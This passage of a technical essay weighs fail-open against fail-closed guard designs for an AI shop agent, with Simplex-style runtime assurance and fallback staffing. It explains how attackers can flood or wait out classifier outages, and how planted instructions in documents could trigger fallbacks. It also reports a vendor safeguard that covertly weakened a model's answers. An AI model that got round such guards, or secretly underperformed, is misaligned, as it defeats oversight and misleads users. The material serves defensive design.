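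Suppose 100,000 refunds include 200 unsafe ones, the usual rate of 1 in 500. Half of the unsafe refunds come with text that makes the classifier time out, but only 1 in 1,000 harmless refunds do. About 100 unsafe and 100 harmless refunds then have no verdict. Since half of these are unsafe, failing open costs £200 per refund on average, and failing closed costs £1.

A shop could therefore reasonably let an action through when the classifier is down for everyone, and stop it when the classifier answers other requests but fails on this one. By this argument, Fiddler's defaults are backwards, since they block actions when the whole guard is unreachable and allow them when an internal check fails. The argument is weaker if those internal checks fail mostly because of general overload.

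LiteLLM's settings come closer to the right distinction, because an operator can allow requests when the guard is unreachable but block them when the guard's reply does not parse. But `unreachable_fallback` treats a timeout as an unreachable guard, even if one long message caused it. To separate the two cases, the shop could send the classifier a short, harmless test message after each timeout. A quick reply would suggest that the original message caused the timeout.

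### Outages that an attacker causes or waits for

Someone who knows that the shop fails open can hold an unsafe request until an outage. A few such requests are enough to change the calculation. About seven refunds go through in ten minutes, so adding one planted refund raises the unsafe share to 1 in 8, well past the threshold. The attacker might learn of the outage from the provider's public status page or by sending the shop test messages.

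An attacker may also be able to cause the outage with traffic alone. AWS's *Quotas* gives a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute, per account and region, for one of Bedrock's guard calls. The shop averages about 69 actions a minute, so at one guard call per action, an attacker would have to raise the shop's traffic to about 22 times its average to reach the limit. A short burst might take less traffic, because AWS may throttle sudden bursts even when the total is below the limit. Any other application that makes the same call from the shop's account and region also counts toward the limit.

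Such a flood also removes the protection if the wrapper lets requests through when the guard returns the resulting errors. The guard vendor NeuralTrust documents a fail-open setting that covers every reply except a success. This includes 429 (too many requests), so an attacker who exhausts the limit switches off the guard. It also includes 401 (rejected credentials), so an expired key would disable the guard until somebody renewed it. LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` covers network errors, timeouts and codes 502, 503 and 504, but not 429 or 401.

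Even occasional attacks during outages can change the answer. Suppose 1 in 20 proposed refunds is unsafe when an attacker is active and 1 in 500 otherwise. The average unsafe share crosses the threshold once about 6% of the refunds proposed during outages are made during an attack. A shop that has never seen such an attack might still expect to exceed 6%, especially if its fail-open policy becomes known. Failing closed is therefore the better default for refunds, even though failing open is cheaper on most days.

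### How failing closed lets others stop the service

If the shop fails closed, the same flood of traffic stops its refunds. The attacker gets no money this way, but a competitor or an extortionist may still want to stop the refunds. Holding refunds for a day would delay 1,000 of them and cost about £2,000, as much as five unsafe refunds. Stopping every action for a day would affect 100,000 actions and cost much more.

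An organisation can also disable its own guard by accident. It can require a Bedrock guard for all its accounts, and AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect identifier for that guard makes every Bedrock call across the organisation fail. Model calls also fail when the caller lacks permission to use the required guard, according to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*. AWS recommends attaching the policy that enforces the guard to a few accounts first.

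A formal proof that a guard never allows a forbidden action does not remove this problem, because the same could be proved of a guard that blocks everything. *AuthGuard-R*, the robot guard, comes with proofs that an action outside the operator's signed mission cannot pass, as long as the policy checker and the signatures work. The proofs explicitly exclude flooding, power failure and other denial of service against the guard.

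Making an outage harder to cause matters more than which way the guard fails, and some measures do this under either policy. The shop can limit each customer's messages before they reach the classifier, reserve part of the classifier's capacity for refunds, and keep the classifier on a separate account from its other applications.

### A separate policy for each action

Failing open and failing closed need not apply to the whole agent. The cost rule gives a different threshold for each kind of action, because the losses differ. A reasonable policy for the shop while its classifier is down might look like this, with fictional costs as before:

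| Action | *L* | *c* | Fail closed above | While the classifier is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | £1 | £0.10 | 1 in 11 | Continue |
| Message to a customer | £50 | £0.50 | 1 in 101 | Send wording that staff approved in advance, hold the rest |
| Refund | £400 | £2 | 1 in 201 | Wait |
| Putting an unshipped order on hold, or passing a case to staff | Small under fixed conditions | High | Not applicable | Continue if the conditions hold |

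Lookups can continue even at the attack rate of 1 in 20. Most of the shop's actions are lookups, so most of the agent's work continues while the refunds and some of the messages wait.

The thresholds depend on one another, however. Wrongly allowing a lookup does little harm because the information stays inside the system. If a planted instruction makes the agent look up a stranger's order, the harm comes when the agent sends the stranger's address out in a message. The personal-data scan runs on the shop's own machines and still works, but it searches for patterns and can miss some personal data. If the shop also let all messages through, it would need a much larger *L* for lookups.

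A lookup can also bring in unchecked text, such as a delivery note with planted instructions. That text stays in the conversation after the classifier recovers and can influence a later refund. OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after the guards have passed it, because otherwise a blocked message goes back to the model on every later turn. A wrapper that fails open during an outage can break this rule by adding unchecked messages to the history. The shop should therefore mark conversations that contain unchecked text and have the classifier check that text before allowing a refund.

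Others have made similar distinctions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance that a policy engine should judge every tool call by what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong, and refuse by default. On the developer site DZone, an engineer describes an agent with access to cloud infrastructure whose guard stopped too many harmless actions. The system now skips this guard for actions that are read-only or explicitly aimed at a test environment, and false alarms fell from 40% to 18%. These figures come from one practitioner, and skipping the guard for such actions at all times gives up more protection than skipping it only during outages. Still, the drop suggests that many of the stopped actions carried little risk if left unchecked.

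A per-action policy works only if the wrapper classifies actions correctly. It should classify them by the tool's name and arguments, never by the model's description of what it is doing. AuthGuard-R converts each proposal to a standard action type before it assesses the risk, so the model cannot get a lower risk class by rewording the request. The engineer on DZone also checks whether the affected resource is currently in live use, since a label in an old file may be wrong. For the shop, "lookup" should mean a call that the order system itself treats as read-only.

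#### Emergency actions

Some actions are more dangerous to stop than to allow. AuthGuard-R's operators can approve emergency actions in advance, each with narrow conditions on when the robot may use it. The shop's closest equivalents are passing a case to human staff and putting an order on hold when a customer reports a stolen card. The shop might allow a hold only if the customer is logged in, the order is theirs and has not shipped, and staff can lift the hold.

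Attackers will look for ways to use these exceptions, so their conditions need to be written as carefully as the refund limit. The attacks in AuthGuard-R's tests included false emergencies, such as a message telling the robot to stop or return to base. In an early trial, the planner proposed a return to base and the guard accepted it. The researchers had intended to allow this only when the battery was low, but the policy did not include that condition. After they added it and replayed the action, the guard rejected it.

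In the trials reported next, language models proposed 109 actions outside the mission in 240 attempts, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. These trials tested a working guard, so they provide no evidence about how the emergency policy performs during an outage.

#### How long to wait for a verdict

The wrapper also needs a time limit after which it treats a slow verdict as missing. The documented defaults are five seconds for MuleSoft, ten for the Prisma AIRS integration and 30 for Gray Swan's. A long limit can cause long delays even when the guard fails open. If an agent makes six tool calls in a row and waits 30 seconds before each, the customer waits three minutes and still gets an unchecked result.

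Retries lengthen the wait for a verdict. LiteLLM can resend a check up to five times after a timeout or a lost connection, and each attempt gets the full time limit. With a five-second limit and five retries, one check can take 30 seconds. LiteLLM does not retry a refused connection, because an endpoint that refuses connections rarely recovers in time. It never retries a block, because a retry would give an unsafe item another chance to pass.

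The shop can also set these limits for each action. A lookup should have a short time limit and no retries, since a customer is waiting for the answer and the lookup will proceed even without a verdict. A refund can have several retries, because the customer won't notice whether the money moves now or half a minute later.

#### Replies that customers read as they appear

Holding an action works only if nothing takes effect before the verdict. Many assistants stream their replies, so the customer sees the text while the model is still writing. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to guard a streamed reply. By default, the guard scans each piece of text before the customer sees it. In asynchronous mode, the customer gets each piece immediately, and the guard stops later pieces if it finds a problem. If the guard crashes halfway through a reply in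 this mode, the customer may already have read text that the guard had not finished checking.

TrueFoundry's gateway does not apply output guards to streamed replies, so selecting "Enforce" does not protect them. The shop can avoid both problems by sending each message only when it is complete.

### What OWASP, NIST and the EU ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The tenth category in its 2025 list is "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*). According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the category covers software that does not prevent an unusual condition, does not notice it, or responds badly to it. Software that reports a crashed guard as "not triggered" fits this category because it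 has not noticed the crash.

Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), which describes the release candidate, lists fail-open behaviour among the category's 24 types of weakness. A security reviewer who follows the OWASP list is therefore likely to question any guard that fails open. The shop would defend failing open on lookups by citing its cost estimates and the rule that holds refunds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Two of its controls apply directly to a broken guard, and neither prescribes failing open or closed. SC-24, "Fail in Known State", requires an organisation to name the failures it plans for, the state the system should enter after each, and the information it must preserve. When the shop's classifier is down, the system could enter a state where lookups continue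 and refunds wait, and the wrapper could preserve the customer's message, the proposed refund and the reason the classifier gave no verdict.

SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", requires a list of failure conditions with a procedure for each. NIST's examples include alerting staff and giving them specific instructions on what to do next, which can range from doing nothing to shutting down processes. "Fail-safe" doesn't specify failing open or failing closed here either, so a team that claims to meet SI-17 still has to write down what its wrapper does on failure.

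Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires resilience against people who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, which would include someone who disables a guard on purpose. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit would.

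Under the original Act, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

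## Designing the fallback

While the shop's classifier is down, its policy is to hold refunds and send only messages that staff approved in advance. That policy doesn't specify who reviews the held refunds, what the customer sees in the meantime, or what happens to a task the agent had half finished. These choices are part of designing the fallback, and they matter even when every guard works, because a correct block leaves the customer waiting just as an outage does.

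### Five kinds of fallback

The possible fallbacks, ordered roughly from the most service preserved to the least, are a less capable model, a fixed reply, read-only operation, human review and a full stop. A less capable model keeps most of the service going, but how useful a fixed reply is depends on the request. It can give a customer the returns address, but not the location of a parcel.

A less capable fallback model can answer the customer's question and continue the conversation. It needs its own guards, as well as prompts and tools that the developers have tried with it. It also needs enough capacity for a sudden rush, which is easy to overlook because the model normally handles little traffic. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, a developer whose fallback model is overloaded gets the first model's refusal. A fallback model from the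 same provider may also be down for the same reason as the first.

A fixed reply is text that staff wrote in advance. It works without any model, as long as a simple rule picks the right text and the chat system can still send it. The usual failure is a reply that doesn't fit the situation. A customer who reports a stolen card may get a note about delivery times, or the reply may promise an answer within the hour when nobody is reading the queue.

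In read-only operation, the agent can look things up but can't change anything. Operators run databases in a similar way. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends letting copies of the database answer queries and putting changes in a queue, so that customers can still submit them while the main database is down. The shop would have to enforce the read-only restriction through the agent's credentials, because a line in the prompt works only if the model obeys it. Postponing changes is also risky, because staff may already have paid a refund by hand by the time the system pays it from the queue.

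Although lookups make up 90% of the shop's actions, read-only operation also preserves less than 90% of the service, because a customer who asks about a parcel needs a reply as well as a lookup. The shop can provide that reply by combining two fallbacks, inserting the delivery date from the order system into a sentence that staff have approved.

Human review can handle cases that no fixed text covers. Reviewers need to see what the agent proposed and why the wrapper held it, and they need the authority to approve it. Review fails when they fall behind or approve everything to keep up, so it needs a fallback too. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and failing closed when no review is available.

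A full stop needs less than any other fallback, only a switch that staff can reach when everything else is broken. It ends all service but may stop less than people expect. Halting the agent doesn't cancel a refund request that the payment system has already accepted, and retries that another program has scheduled may still run.

Most fallbacks rarely run, which makes them hard to trust. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that a fallback can worsen a failure, and that the bug responsible may stay hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The shop can reduce this risk by using its fallbacks every day. If approved wording answers common questions in normal service, an outage only increases the number of messages that use it.

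### Handing over to a weaker model

Two model developers have put the first kind of fallback into wide use, both because users might ask for dangerous help. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions on average.

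That average includes many sessions that never involve a screened subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from outside testers, whose questions include far more science. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the figure was about 35%, and some of the fallbacks happened mid-task. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

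The Vals AI results also show how much a fallback can raise a benchmark score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when the testers counted each refusal as a failure.

Many of the fallbacks were false alarms, as Anthropic had expected. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. If it did, most of the biology fallbacks at launch had stopped harmless questions. A usable fallback makes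 such broad blocking easier to defend because it lowers *c*, the loss from stopping a harmless item, so the operator can use a stricter guard.

One of Fable 5's safeguards would deliberately weaken the model's help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user, according to a paragraph in its 319-page safety document (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it "secret sabotage", and within about a day the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

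Even when a hidden fallback affects only a tiny share of traffic, it casts doubt on every answer, because users can't tell which ones it weakened. A researcher who gets poor advice may blame the question or their own code, and can't report a false alarm they don't know about. A visible fallback lets attackers learn which wording triggers the classifier, but an operator who wants to find and fix false alarms will usually have to accept that risk.

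Even a disclosed switch can be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. A program that calls Fable 5 directly gets no fallback unless its developer turns one on. Without one, the program receives a refusal with the usual success code. Anthropic's fallback responds only to classifier refusals. If the requested model is overloaded or fails, the program gets an error, and the developer has to build a separate fallback for that.

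OpenAI used a similar design for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that its classifiers for suspicious cybersecurity activity might also affect legitimate work. Flagged requests went to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's guide. Users did not always know their requests had been rerouted. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user who complained of false triggers quoted a notice in which OpenAI said only that it planned to tell people about the rerouting. By April, the guide described a visible message. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI delays the answer while it runs an extra check, and may give the user the option of switching to a faster, weaker model.

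#### How far this resembles Simplex

Both designs are structured roughly like Simplex but lack its verified fallback. Nobody has verified Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.2, and a learned classifier controls the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safety checks and may also block the request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

A weaker model can't help an attacker as much, which is the argument for falling back to one. This holds where the harm takes skill, as designing a virus does. But sending £3,000 to a stranger takes one tool call, which a weaker model with access to the refund tool could make just as well. The weaker model might also follow planted instructions more readily. An attacker could even try to trigger the fallback by planting text in a document, because Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 read files and search results as well as the user's message.

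The shop should therefore take the refund tool away from any model it falls back to. Safety then depends on the second model lacking a permission, which a reviewer can check completely, rather than on that model's judgement. This design is closer to Simplex, although the second model can still write a misleading message.

### Three tests of a safe state

The other fallbacks leave work waiting, so they need a safe state in which it can wait. For any proposed safe state, a designer can check whether the system can reach it from the middle of a task, whether staying in it is harmless for as long as the outage might last, and whether it works without whatever has just failed.

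A held refund usually passes the first test, because the wrapper can stop the call before it reaches the payment system. It fails if the agent has already told the customer the money is on its way. A ten-minute wait is harmless, so it passes the second test, but a week-long wait does not. The third test is easy to fail without noticing. If the reviewers' software uses the primary model to summarise each case, an outage of that model removes the summaries just as the cases start to arrive.

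Moving to a safe state can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the driverless car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and an accompanying technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. Remote staff connected within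 five seconds, but the car was already moving. It reached 7.7 mph before a spinning wheel triggered a degraded mode, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the wheel spin, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. The fallback ran as designed but relied on a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's location. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that the designers may have been reacting to public criticism of earlier robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic.

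A software fallback can make the same mistake by cancelling unfinished work too soon. If the classifier crashes halfway through a refund, it is safer to freeze the task and find out what has already happened than to immediately cancel whatever the agent had started. Cancelling is another action, and the wrapper would base it on records that the crash may have left wrong.

### Tasks that stop halfway

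Suppose the agent sends the payment system a request to refund £38 for the broken kettle, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the fallback resends the request, the customer may get £76, but if it treats the refund as complete, the customer may get nothing.

One remedy is compensation, a later action that undoes an earlier one. Database designers use the term "saga" for a long task split into steps with such undo actions. Compensation works well for a hold on an order, which staff can lift. A refund is harder to undo, because the shop would have to charge the customer again, and nobody can unsend a message. The agent should take the reversible steps first and tell the customer about the refund only after the payment system has confirmed it.

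Another remedy is to make retries safe. The wrapper gives each refund a fixed identifier, and the payment system ignores any later request with the same identifier. Engineers call such a request idempotent, because repeating it changes nothing.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how well these precautions work. The study used 96 responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases. Xu replayed the proposed actions, which were adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case to its next stage, while deliberately causing faults. The ten kinds of fault included a crash just before an action took effect, a crash just after, a lost reply and a failed log write. The system that received the actions kept its own record, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the agent's software had recorded. Xu planned 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

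The full design recorded each action before starting it, gave it a fixed identifier, and, after a crash, checked with the receiving system whether the action had taken effect. Three simpler designs did none of this. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each simpler design duplicated 117 actions, while the full design duplicated none.

Xu then removed parts of the full design. Without the step of asking the receiving system, the software still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. In the shop, the customer would not be refunded twice, but staff would be unable to tell them whether the £38 was coming. Without the written record and related features, successful recoveries fell from 300 out of 300 to 200, but because four features were removed at once, the result doesn't show which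 of them mattered.

In a follow-up with lost or late replies, the simpler designs repeated 66 of 100 actions. They never moved a case to its next stage twice, because the receiving system checked that the case was still at the earlier stage and rejected the second request. The shop could add a similar check by having the payment system refuse to refund an item twice. This would work even if a human reviewer, who has no identifier to reuse, sent the second request.

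The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest. On the slower machine, it could still handle three a second, or about 259,000 a day, far more than the shop's 1,000 daily refunds. Log failures were a more serious problem. The software would not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 actions in those trials stayed unresolved. A full disk could delay the shop's refunds in the same way.

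These counts don't estimate how often such faults occur in service. One researcher built all the designs and the receiving system, and the trials reused the same 24 cases many times. The protection also depends on the receiving system honouring the identifiers, so the shop should confirm that its payment provider does this.

Whoever takes over a task needs to know which steps are finished, which never started and which are in doubt, but a fallback model may lack this information. When Claude's fallback takes over partway through a streamed reply, it receives only the text the first model wrote. Anthropic also tells developers to drop the first model's unfinished tool calls from the conversation. If a shop's program had run one of those calls as soon as it arrived and issued a refund, the second model would see no trace of the refund and might propose it again. The program should therefore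 run tool calls only after the reply is complete.

### When many cases need a person at once

Staff who easily handle occasional requests may not cope when a single event causes thousands. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came so fast that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

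*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, describes the consequences. Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so responders had to wait for help moving the cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

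Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it fails the second test of a safe state when hundreds of cars do it on the same streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and had not adapted them to its current scale. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote staff it has per car.

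The shop can work out its staffing before an outage. Suppose the classifier goes down and every outgoing message needs human review. The agent writes 9,000 messages a day, or 6.25 a minute. Five reviewers who spend two minutes on each message clear 2.5 a minute, so the queue grows by 3.75 a minute. After an hour, 225 messages are waiting, and the newest will wait 90 minutes. After eight hours, 1,800 are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 hours. The five reviewers could keep up only by spending 48 seconds on each message, which would make careless approvals more likely.

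Thirteen reviewers could keep up, but few shops have eight spare people available at any hour, and sending fewer messages to the queue costs less. Suppose approved wording covers 70% of messages, and reviewers also handle the waiting refunds, at two minutes each. The table assumes that work arrives at a steady rate.

| What goes to review | Reviewers | Arriving per minute | Cleared per minute | Waiting after an hour | Wait for the last |
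|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 225 | 90 minutes |
| Every message | 13 | 6.25 | 6.5 | No growing queue | Short |
| 30% of messages | 5 | 1.88 | 2.5 | No growing queue | Short |
| 30% of messages and all refunds | 5 | 2.57 | 2.5 | About 4 | Under 2 minutes |
| 30% of messages and all refunds | 6 | 2.57 | 3.0 | No growing queue | Short |

Six reviewers are enough on average but not at busy times. If the outage happens on an evening when traffic is double the average, about 128 items will be waiting after an hour, and the last will wait 43 minutes. Customers may also send extra messages asking why nobody has replied.

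Reviewers should take urgent cases first, so that a report of a stolen card does not wait behind questions about delivery. The queue also needs a maximum length. If the shop has five reviewers and wants to keep waits to 30 minutes or less, it should close the queue at 75 items. Later customers would get a fixed reply with a realistic time for an answer, and their refunds would stay on hold.

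## Deciding when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back

A fallback helps only if it takes over in time. Holding a refund does nothing once the payment system has paid it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can prevent the crash. The switching logic has to act while the fallback can still work, and the Simplex architecture turns this requirement into a rule with a proof.

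### The Simplex rule and its proof

The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Every state in the set is safe, and if the fallback acts in any of them, the next state is also in the set. Before each action by the primary controller, the switching logic predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

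*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the recoverable set with a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so its state is recoverable if every obstacle is farther away than that. Suppose the rover is moving at 4 metres per second, can slow by 2 metres per second each second, and is 5 metres from a rock. It needs 4 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable. The primary controller then outputs a command to hold this speed for another half second. That would leave the rover 3 metres from the rock and still needing 4 metres to stop. The switching logic therefore rejects the command and brakes, even though the command would not have caused a collision during that half second.

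The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in the recoverable set. At each step, if the primary controller's action goes ahead, the next state is in the set because the switching logic has checked it. If the fallback acts, the next state is in the set by definition. The system therefore never leaves the set, and since the set contains no unsafe states, the system is never unsafe. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works.

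The argument holds only if the fallback keeps the system in the set, the prediction is correct, the switching logic knows the current state, and the check finishes before the action takes effect. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that the original work on Simplex and many later papers assume a verified fallback and correct switching logic. Verifying a fallback is hard because the proof has to cover unlimited time, but without that proof the guarantee is lost.

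The methods for computing the recoverable set tend to leave out some recoverable states, so the switching logic hands over to the fallback unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem while the system runs. When the primary controller proposes an action that would take the system outside the known set, the fallback takes over, and the software then tries to prove that the fallback could also have recovered after the rejected action. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new states to the set and no longer stops the primary controller from entering them.

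Prediction matters because a check on the current state alone often comes too late. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with a faulty planner that could skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel. They tested each type of monitor in 108 runs. The car completed 44% of its missions with no monitor, and the same share with a monitor that judged only the current state, even though that monitor detected 41% of the faults. With a monitor that predicted where each command would lead, the car completed 73%. The predictive monitor used the fallback about 5 times per run, compared with 30 for the current-state monitor.

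### Checking a recovery plan at each step

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. Its switching logic always keeps a recovery plan it has already checked. When the primary controller proposes a command, the fallback controller computes a new plan that starts with this command and ends in a state the system can stay in indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. The switching logic then simulates the new plan. If every state along it is safe, the new plan replaces the old one, and the system carries out the proposed command. If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next step of the old plan.

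The proof is again by induction, but this time it shows that if the switching logic holds a safe plan at one step, it will hold one at the next. The proof requires a safe first plan and an accurate simulation, but both controllers can be wrong. In one test, imperfect neural networks steered a group of simulated F-16s across a circle. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. Under Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

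Switching logic that rejected every new plan would also be safe by this proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the primary controller always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switching logic accepts every safe plan.

A wrapper around a language model can apply this idea by requiring a recovery plan before each tool call. If the call would put an order on hold, the plan is for staff to lift the hold, and the wrapper can check that the order system would let them. There is usually no such plan for a refund.

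### Which tool calls leave a way back

In the shop, a state is recoverable if human staff could take over and put everything right at an acceptable cost. A lookup or a hold keeps the state recoverable. Changing a delivery address does too, until the parcel leaves the warehouse. If the agent changes an address and then releases the order for dispatch, the release is the irreversible step, so a guard should check the address again before allowing it, even if it approved the change an hour earlier.

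A refund can't be reversed, but the shop can still apply the Simplex rule if it defines safety as a limit on total loss. Suppose the shop allows small refunds while its classifier is down, up to a total of £500. The state is the amount paid so far, and the fallback is to pay nothing more. To predict the next state, the shop adds the requested refund to the amount already paid. If it has paid £480, a £38 refund would bring the total to £518, so that refund has to wait.

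This works only if the wrapper has the correct total. If two £38 refunds arrive together when the total is £450, each one alone would bring it to £488, so both pass and the shop pays out £526. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule checker for tool calls that avoids this error. The checker records a reservation before each approved call runs and counts that reservation in later decisions. If the call's outcome is unknown, the checker keeps the reservation and does not retry the call automatically.

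When nobody can specify which states are recoverable, a model can try to learn this. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's next action would make a later failure unavoidable, and to choose a safer action if so. In one task, the agent had to get a shopping cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. A cart is recoverable if removing its five most expensive items would bring it under $50. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but a simple program that removed the most expensive items first would have succeeded with every recoverable cart.

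In simulated driving, where the set is harder to write down, the trained guard reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 85% for a version that could see the exact state of the simulation. But the trained guard missed 44% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues also paired a fallback with a monitor trained to spot only immediate failures. Success hardly improved, because the warnings came too late for the fallback to help. Their method also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, and few shops can reliably simulate their customers.

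### What fails for free text

Three of the four premises fail for an ordinary message to a customer. The fallback can send a correction but can't make the customer forget the first message. The wrapper can't reliably predict what the customer will do after reading it and can't observe what the customer believes. The premise about time is easy to satisfy because the wrapper can hold the message until the check finishes.

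Some messages become wrong only after they are sent. For example, a promise that a parcel will arrive on Friday may depend on a courier who hasn't collected it yet. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that no monitor confined to one level of the system can certify a property that depends on information that arrives later.

Sankar and colleagues measured how much harm attacks can still do when a checker screens an agent's tool calls. Some of the planted or malicious instructions they tested could do harm through the text of the agent's reply alone. In the customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the checker and 30.2% with it. The checker was much more effective against attacks that needed a tool call. In the telecom tests, for example, it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1%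 to 2.4%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The checker was configured to block nearly all changes, and the telecom result is favourable partly because the legitimate tasks there rarely required any. Across all subjects, the share of legitimate tasks that succeeded fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Other projects that draw on Simplex acknowledge this limit. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, keeps the separation between the model that proposes an action and the program that judges it, but states that it does not offer the formal guarantee. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question. The shop can get close to a guarantee for messages if it restricts the agent to wording that staff have approved, but for anything else it has only a filter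 that will sometimes make mistakes.

### How retries weaken a guard

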